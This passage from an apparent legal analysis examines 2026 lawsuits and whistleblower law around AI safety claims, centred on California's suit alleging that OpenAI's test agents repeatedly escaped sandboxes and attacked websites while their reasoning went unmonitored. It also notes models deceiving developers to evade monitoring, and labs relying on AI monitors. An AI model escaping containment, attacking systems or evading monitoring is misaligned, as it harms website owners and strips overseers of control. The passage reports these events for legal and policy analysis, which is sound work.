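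Congress could override both laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a long freeze on state AI regulation. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to replace many of them, but a presidential order cannot repeal a state statute. A comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). A federal law that gave Washington sole power to regulate frontier models would probably override SB 53. General consumer laws would probably be safer, because they apply to every business and Congress would have to specifically exempt AI companies from them.

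### California v. OpenAI

When Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, he relied on laws much older than SB 53. The cover of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which dates from the 1930s, and a nuisance provision from 1872.

OpenAI said that it used appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products, robustly monitored its models, and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. The California Department of Justice calls these statements misleading to customers and the public. It also says OpenAI broke its own internal policies by continuing tests despite evidence that its security could not contain the models.

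The most specific allegation is about monitoring. Arntz (2026), in *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*, reports that OpenAI had promised continuous monitoring but, according to the state, did not check the models' reasoning live in the environments where it was training and testing them. This reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, can reveal that the model is planning to break out. The state also says the Preparedness Framework itself called for continuous, robust monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

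OpenAI could point out that its tools raised alerts before the attack, so it was doing some monitoring. It could also argue that the framework described safeguards for particular risks and did not promise that someone would watch every experiment. The state will have to find the sentences that customers read and show how a reasonable person would have understood them. The state's own summary of OpenAI's assurances, "strict control and with constant oversight", will not be enough.

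Each of the two legal theories makes up for a weakness in the other. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice is "fraudulent" under this law if it was likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI knew its statements were false or that anyone lost money. But the deception claim fails if a judge finds the statements too vague.

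The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any statement. A public nuisance is something that substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the community shares, such as the use of a road. California argues that OpenAI's tests interfere with people's ability to safely use their property, including their computers. Governments have had mixed results with this theory. California cities and counties used it to get $305 million from paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 a California judge and Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it in cases against opioid manufacturers. A judge may also doubt that separate break-ins at a few organisations injured the public as a whole.

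California did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, although it alleges that OpenAI ignored its own framework, which is close to what that law forbids. Bonta's office could still try to use SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, under which a business practice that breaks another law can count as unlawful. Depending on SB 53 would be risky, because it did not apply to anything OpenAI said before 2026, the state would have to connect the testing failures to a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and OpenAI could argue that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

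The state wants an injunction requiring safer testing, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up money it earned by breaking the law. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The total depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as a violation. The two defendants together would owe at most $400,000 if the judge counts each of 80 losses of control, or $5 billion if the judge counts each of a million Californians who received a misleading assurance. Judges can choose a lower amount and must consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge had counted the individual brochures and other communications.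 OpenAI's blog posts and frameworks went to far more people than those brochures, but fewer of the posts and frameworks were advertisements.

The injunction may matter more than the penalties because it could make "we monitor our tests," a statement OpenAI can now delete, legally binding, with penalties of up to $6,000 for each further violation. OpenAI's voluntary measures have been much easier to end. According to Headwaters Wire, the state notes that the company announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

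OpenAI has not yet answered the claims in detail. Barmann quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that the company takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but those incidents are no defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own monitoring. If anything, OpenAI had less excuse for reassuring the public if it knew that every lab had this problem.

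### Grok's safety and the nonprofits' suit

A week later, on 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued the company behind Grok. *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (Claims Journal, 2026) identifies the company as SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. The states allege that Grok's "spicy" mode produced sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent (Stanciuc, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, 2026). These are the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the chatbot.

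The News International's *Two States sue SpaceX over Grok-generated deepfakes and alleged safety failures* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of breaching consumer protection laws by falsely marketing Grok and the social network X as generally safe. Much of the case is about harmful images. The states are seeking civil penalties. SpaceX had not commented on the suits at the time, though its representatives had previously said that appropriate protections and strict controls were in place.

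SpaceX's prospectus may help the states, because the company had used it months earlier to warn investors about the risks of the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes. When a company warns investors about a danger but tells customers the product is safe, prosecutors and attorneys general can cite the warning as evidence that it knew of the danger and the assurance as the misleading claim. The states' evidence is also easier to get than California's, because anyone can see what Grok produced, whereas only OpenAI's staff could see whether anyone was monitoring its tests.

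On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a single lawsuit under California's Unfair Competition Law. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The nonprofits ask only for an injunction, not money.

Their suit relies on the companies' own warnings rather than on false reassurances. The plaintiffs write in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that, "unfortunately", the companies "are not wrong". They quote Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They argue that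 companies that believe this and have no reliable way to control their models are acting unlawfully by continuing to build them.

They also cite Anthropic's warning about uninsurable catastrophes, from an amendment to its registration statement filed two days earlier. Anthropic had told investors that its statements about the risks of AI might be used against it in litigation, as this warning was.

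The nonprofits face problems that a state does not. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff and resources to respond to a threat to its mission, which may help these plaintiffs. They must also persuade a judge to stop five of the country's most valuable companies from doing something that no statute clearly forbids, and the judge could easily decide to leave that question to legislators.

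The suit also gives executives another reason to say less in public about the dangers of AI. SB 53 limits how far they can go, since a developer that denied a catastrophic risk it knew about would be making a misleading statement. But the law doesn't require executives to say publicly how likely human extinction is.

### The monitoring claim under consumer law and SB 53

These routes differ from securities law mainly in what the plaintiff has to prove and whose losses count.

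| Route | Proof of intent | Proof of loss | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5, investors' suit | Intent or severe recklessness | Yes, and that the falsehood caused it | People who bought or sold the securities |
| Section 11 | None | The shares must have lost value, but the company has to prove any other cause | Buyers of the registered shares |
| Unfair Competition Law, state's suit | None | None | Customers and the public |
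| Unfair Competition Law, private suit | None | The plaintiff must have lost money or property | Customers and the public |
| SB 53 | None, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | None | The public |
| Public nuisance, state's suit | Depends on the conduct, not on a statement | No financial loss, but a substantial interference with a public right | The community |

A large developer in California might post the monitoring claim on its website, written by an employee who honestly believed it. That belief could defeat an investor lawsuit under Rule 10b-5, but it would not matter under the Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general could sue under that law before any incident affected the share price, and even if only the founders' families owned shares.

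He would still need to connect the claim to the public. It would help if the company had repeated it in sales material for hospitals or banks, which would care a great deal whether a supplier's agents might escape. If the claim appeared only in a technical appendix that a few researchers read, a judge might doubt that it was likely to deceive ordinary customers.

SB 53 would apply if the claim was about how the company managed catastrophic risk or whether it was following its framework. The company would struggle to argue that "all our internal tests" referred to routine security if its framework listed sealed environments and constant monitoring as protections against dangerous models. The good-faith exception would then depend, much as an SEC negligence case would, on whether the company should have checked the claim first.

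The attorney general might find it easier to pursue the company's conduct than its statement. If the company promised constant monitoring in its framework but nobody was monitoring, it broke its duty to follow the framework, and the good-faith exception does not apply to that duty. But the maximum penalty for each violation would be $1 million, about 0.0002% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. A company that wanted to avoid even that penalty could rewrite its framework to say that it "aims to monitor higher-risk tests where appropriate".

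The word "monitoring" could also mislead. Johnson reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing. A company that did this could truthfully say that its monitoring never stopped. Many customers would assume that a person was watching, and the state could argue under the Unfair Competition Law that a literally true statement had deceived them. The company could avoid this argument by adding that the monitoring was done "by another AI model", but the statement would then be much less reassuring.

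## What do whistleblowers add?

When an AI company promises constant monitoring, the people who run its tests can tell whether the monitor is a person or another AI model and whether anyone looks at its alerts, but someone who only reads the promise cannot. Most legal action over a false safety claim would have to start with one of these insiders, because investors need internal facts before a judge will let their suit continue, the SEC needs a reason to investigate, and members of Congress need to know what to ask.

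Outsiders occasionally find signs of problems without a whistleblower. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's own publications and accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Hugging Face could examine its own servers after what the California Department of Justice describes as an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. But neither could have seen that OpenAI's staff had let testing continue after an alert in June. The public knows this only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

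Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged financial frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Insiders are probably even more important for checking safety claims, because nobody audits a developer's test logs. The same study found that 82% of the employees who gave their names lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

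### Awards and gag clauses

Since 2010 the SEC has paid people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that fiscal year. It received about 27,000 tips, although two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. About 11% of tips concerned corporate disclosures and finances, the category that best fits a false safety claim.

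The $1 million threshold for whistleblower awards is a problem for AI safety. The SEC imposed no penalty on Presto and just under $500,000 on First American, so an insider who reported either company would have received no award. Boeing's $200 million penalty could have produced an award of $20 million to $60 million. An employee can therefore expect a large award for reporting a lie that preceded a disaster, but perhaps none for reporting the same lie after a near miss, when the report could do more good.

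A tip must be voluntary to qualify for an SEC award. It does not count as voluntary if the SEC, another federal agency, Congress or a state attorney general has already asked the person about the same subject in an investigation. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in October, so those executives may no longer be able to win awards for tips on the same subjects. People whose main job is compliance or internal audit usually qualify only after reporting inside the company and waiting 120 days. It is unclear whether this rule applies to someone who checks that a developer is following its safety framework.

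The programme has become less generous. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, from the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News, reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided that quarter, after a year with the lowest total since 2017. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) found that total payments later rose slightly but the average award kept shrinking. Awards usually come years after the tip, so the recent fall in SEC penalties will probably reduce awards further.

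The SEC also protects tips through Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting it about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact, or threatening to, breaks the rule. The rule covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up any whistleblower award. The SEC does not have to show that an agreement silenced anyone. But the rule only protects contact with the SEC, so a company can still use a contract to stop former employees from criticising it to a newspaper.

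### Telling the SEC or telling the boss

The Dodd-Frank Act, which created the awards, also lets an employee sue for reinstatement and double back pay if the employer retaliates. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. Under the SEC's current rules, that report must be in writing.

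Most companies ask employees to raise problems with a manager first. An employee who does so has no protection under Dodd-Frank until they also write to the SEC.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or a breach of an SEC rule, whether they tell a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. If the company retaliates, the employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that employees need not prove that the company meant to retaliate. They need to show only that the report contributed to the company's decision, and the company must then prove that it would have made the same decision without the report.

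The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protection mainly covers employees of companies that have listed securities or must file reports with the SEC. For a company going public, protection begins when its registration statement takes effect. That happened at Anthropic on 18 November 2026 and has not happened at OpenAI. So an employee who tells the company's lawyers that a sentence about testing in a draft prospectus is false has no protection under the act, even though this is the best time to correct the sentence. The employee could get Dodd-Frank's protection by writing to the SEC at the same time, but few people would want to report their employer over a draft.

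### Dangers that break no law

Both acts protect reports of suspected securities violations or shareholder fraud. If a company has already told investors that a model is dangerous, an engineer who believes the same may have no fraud to report. Anthropic's 90 pages of risk factors make this problem more likely at Anthropic than at a developer that discloses less.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who, before the Hugging Face attack, saw that the model might break out and warned a government body. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it generally protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of legal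 violations, though New York's is an exception.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. That is a judgement about danger, and it does not identify a false statement to investors. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites sources who said his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill that senators were negotiating. A confidential tip could not have had that effect so quickly. But Coxon gave up his equity to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and none of these laws would compensate him for it.

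### Laws written for AI employees

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering the monitoring claim. Any employee of a developer can report a violation of the law to the authorities. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that violations include misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow the published framework. California already protected employees who reported suspected violations of any law, and deceiving customers or investors was illegal long before SB 53, so LawAI may slightly overstate the change when it says employees can now correct such statements for the first time. But an employee no longer has to work out which older law a misleading safety framework breaks.

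"Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, get further protection. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. It is unclear how many employees are covered. An engineer who handles monitoring alerts probably qualifies, because Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* counts some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring as critical safety incidents. A marketing employee who discovered that the monitoring claim was false probably would not qualify, but could still report the claim as a violation.

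Contractors get neither protection. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators removed them from the bill while narrowing it. Developers often use contractors to attack models in tests, so the exclusion affects some of the people most likely to see an escape.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell the board about reports every quarter. The board updates could be valuable in a derivative suit, because a director who had received three of them describing tests that no one watched could hardly claim to have had no warning.

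The penalties are much weaker. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, a negligible amount for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat because it can lead to damages and a court order, and the California Legislature added lawyers' fees for employees who win. LawAI warns that reporting a danger that breaks no law may have no effect, because the attorney general has no clear power to act on it.

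Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger fell below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The proposal does not appear to have become law.

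In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a website where people connected to a developer can anonymously report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act and exchange messages with officials. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report such breaches, including contractors. But that law works through the national laws of member states, so an engineer in San Francisco could use the website and still have little protection under EU law if their employer fired them.

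### OpenAI's exit agreements and Devin Kim's dismissal

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that he risked nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

That July the AP reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted its workers. They alleged that the agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to regulators. Both terms would have been serious problems under Rule 21F-17. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

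The SEC has not announced a case in the two years since. The complaint may still have encouraged OpenAI to revise its contracts, but press coverage of Kokotajlo's equity had already prompted it to start. A successful case would have helped future whistleblowers, but it would not have shown whether any of OpenAI's safety claims were false.

Devin Kim, an early employee of xAI, sued it and SpaceX for retaliation in a California court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX listed its shares. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected his proposed safeguards for Grok, then fired him in September 2025 just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately comment, and no court appears to have ruled on his claims. *Former xAI Engineer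 Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary, adds that Kim says he lost equity when xAI fired him.

Kim's lawyers wrote that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". They probably chose this wording because xAI fired Kim before SB 53 took effect. He therefore needs to connect his warnings to lawbreaking, and warning of danger alone may not be enough. Sarbanes-Oxley would not help him either, because xAI was still a private company and did not yet belong to SpaceX.

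Kim does not accuse xAI of misleading investors. No insider's complaint to the SEC accusing an AI laboratory of misleading investors about safety appears to have become public in 2026, but the SEC keeps tips confidential, so some may exist. The known requests to the SEC came from outsiders and concerned other subjects. For example, Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* mentions that SOC Investment Group asked the SEC to evaluate SpaceX's filings because it doubted the "accuracy and reliability of financials".

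### Frances Haugen and Facebook

The fullest test of this route happened at Facebook. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, each comparing Facebook's public statements with internal documents that seemed to contradict them.

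Facebook had said that its software found more than 90% of the hate speech it removed, but an internal document disclosed by a whistleblower estimated that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of the hate speech on its platform. Both figures could be right, because the first counted only hate speech that Facebook removed. Facebook replied that a better measure was how much hate speech users saw, which it said was falling. An AI developer could mislead investors in the same way by saying that its monitors had caught 95% of known escapes.

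The SEC has never announced a case against Facebook over Haugen's complaints. The usual five-year limit on civil penalties has now passed for the statements she challenged. She had unusually good evidence and exceptional publicity, so an AI employee with strong documents may still not get the SEC to bring a case.

Congress moved much faster. Haugen revealed her identity on television on 3 October 2021 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. In December the same senators questioned the head of Instagram, which Facebook owns. Two of them then wrote the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger bill, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

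Facebook's shareholders had internal evidence at the start of their lawsuit, which shareholders usually lack. In November 2021 Ohio's attorney general sued the company on behalf of a state pension fund and other investors, alleging that they had lost more than $100 billion. But proving what caused the loss would be difficult, because Facebook's shares fell almost 5% on the first trading day after Haugen's interview, the same day its services stopped working for about six hours. The lawsuit does not appear to have produced a verdict or a settlement.

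Haugen's documents helped most under consumer law, which let officials act on public harm without first finding harm to investors. In November 2021, a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. Two years later, 33 states jointly sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, accusing it of deceiving the public about how safe its products were for children. Haugen deserves only part of the credit, because the states gathered much more evidence of their own.

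Employees of AI companies may find it harder to do what Haugen did. Facebook let many employees read internal research, but an AI developer can, for sound security reasons, restrict its incident reports to a few people. It can then easily guess who leaked one.

### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

Companies worry that whistleblowers will expose trade secrets. This worry is reasonable for AI developers. A report on how an agent escaped might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed, and a document about training methods could save a competitor months of work.

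Congress dealt with part of this problem in 2016, when it barred companies from using trade-secret law against anyone who gives a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The protection does not cover someone who posts a secret on social media, and it probably does not cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. Nor does it let employees copy whatever they like, since courts often ask whether an employee took more than the report required. To report on the monitoring claim, an employee would need little more than a list of the nights when nobody was on duty, which would be almost useless to a competitor.

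Employees can also be wrong. An engineer who sees that one team ignored an alert may not know that another team was watching the same test. Even Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, relied partly on unchecked second-hand accounts in his memo about Sam Altman.

The laws protect whistleblowers who make reasonable mistakes. Officials can investigate a confidential tip before accusing anyone, so an error does much less damage than it would in a viral post. The SEC can also bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in its 2025 fiscal year. Under SB 53, a covered employee can use the anonymous channel in good faith, but if the company discovers who they are, they are protected only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief.

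Companies have a stronger objection to the federal bill. Researchers disagree about how dangerous AI models are, so a manager might struggle to discipline someone who called every new release a substantial danger. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have had this standard for decades. Judges have experience with it, but in a leading case the danger was too few police officers in Washington's parks, which is much easier to assess than a model's hidden abilities. The monitoring claim would not raise this difficulty, because an employee can report that nobody was on duty without judging how dangerous the model is.

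### An engineer who knows the monitoring claim is false

Suppose an engineer in California reads the monitoring claim in an investor presentation, but the duty roster shows that nobody watched the tests on two weekends in June. Suppose also that the claim concerns catastrophic risk, so that SB 53 applies. The table shows which laws would protect the engineer from retaliation by a large developer.

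| Whom the engineer tells | At a listed developer | At a private developer |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | Sarbanes-Oxley and California law | California law |
| The SEC, in writing | Dodd-Frank, Sarbanes-Oxley and California law, with a possible award | Dodd-Frank and California law, with a possible award |
| California's attorney general | California law | California law |
| A member of Congress | Sarbanes-Oxley | Possibly California law, if a committee is investigating |
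| The EU's AI Office | Mainly people working in Europe have protection | Mainly people working in Europe have protection |
| A journalist, or the public | Generally none of these laws | Generally none of these laws |

California law helps most at private companies, because it protects employees who internally report any suspected legal violation, including securities fraud. In a state without such a law, an engineer who told only a manager would, like Somers, have no Dodd-Frank protection from retaliation.

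The SEC is the only one of these recipients that might pay the engineer, but the expected award may be smaller than the expected loss. Suppose the engineer has $5 million in shares that the company will take back if they leave, and sees a one in five chance of losing the job for reporting. The expected loss is $1 million, while a one in twenty chance of a $10 million award gives an expected award of $500,000. A retaliation suit might recover some of the loss, though probably years later.

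The attorney general would pay nothing but could act on the report more easily, since consumer law requires less proof. The report would also solve a problem California has had with OpenAI, which is that officials who don't know what happened have to ask for everything, and the company can argue for months about what that includes. With the engineer's two dates, they could demand the duty roster and the alert log for those weekends.

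The engineer might prefer to resign and say nothing. If investors' lawyers got in touch later, the engineer could help them without being named, because judges give weight to an unnamed former employee's account if the complaint explains how that person knew the facts. But the engineer's confidentiality agreement might forbid that conversation, and Rule 21F-17 would not override it, because the rule protects only communication with the SEC.
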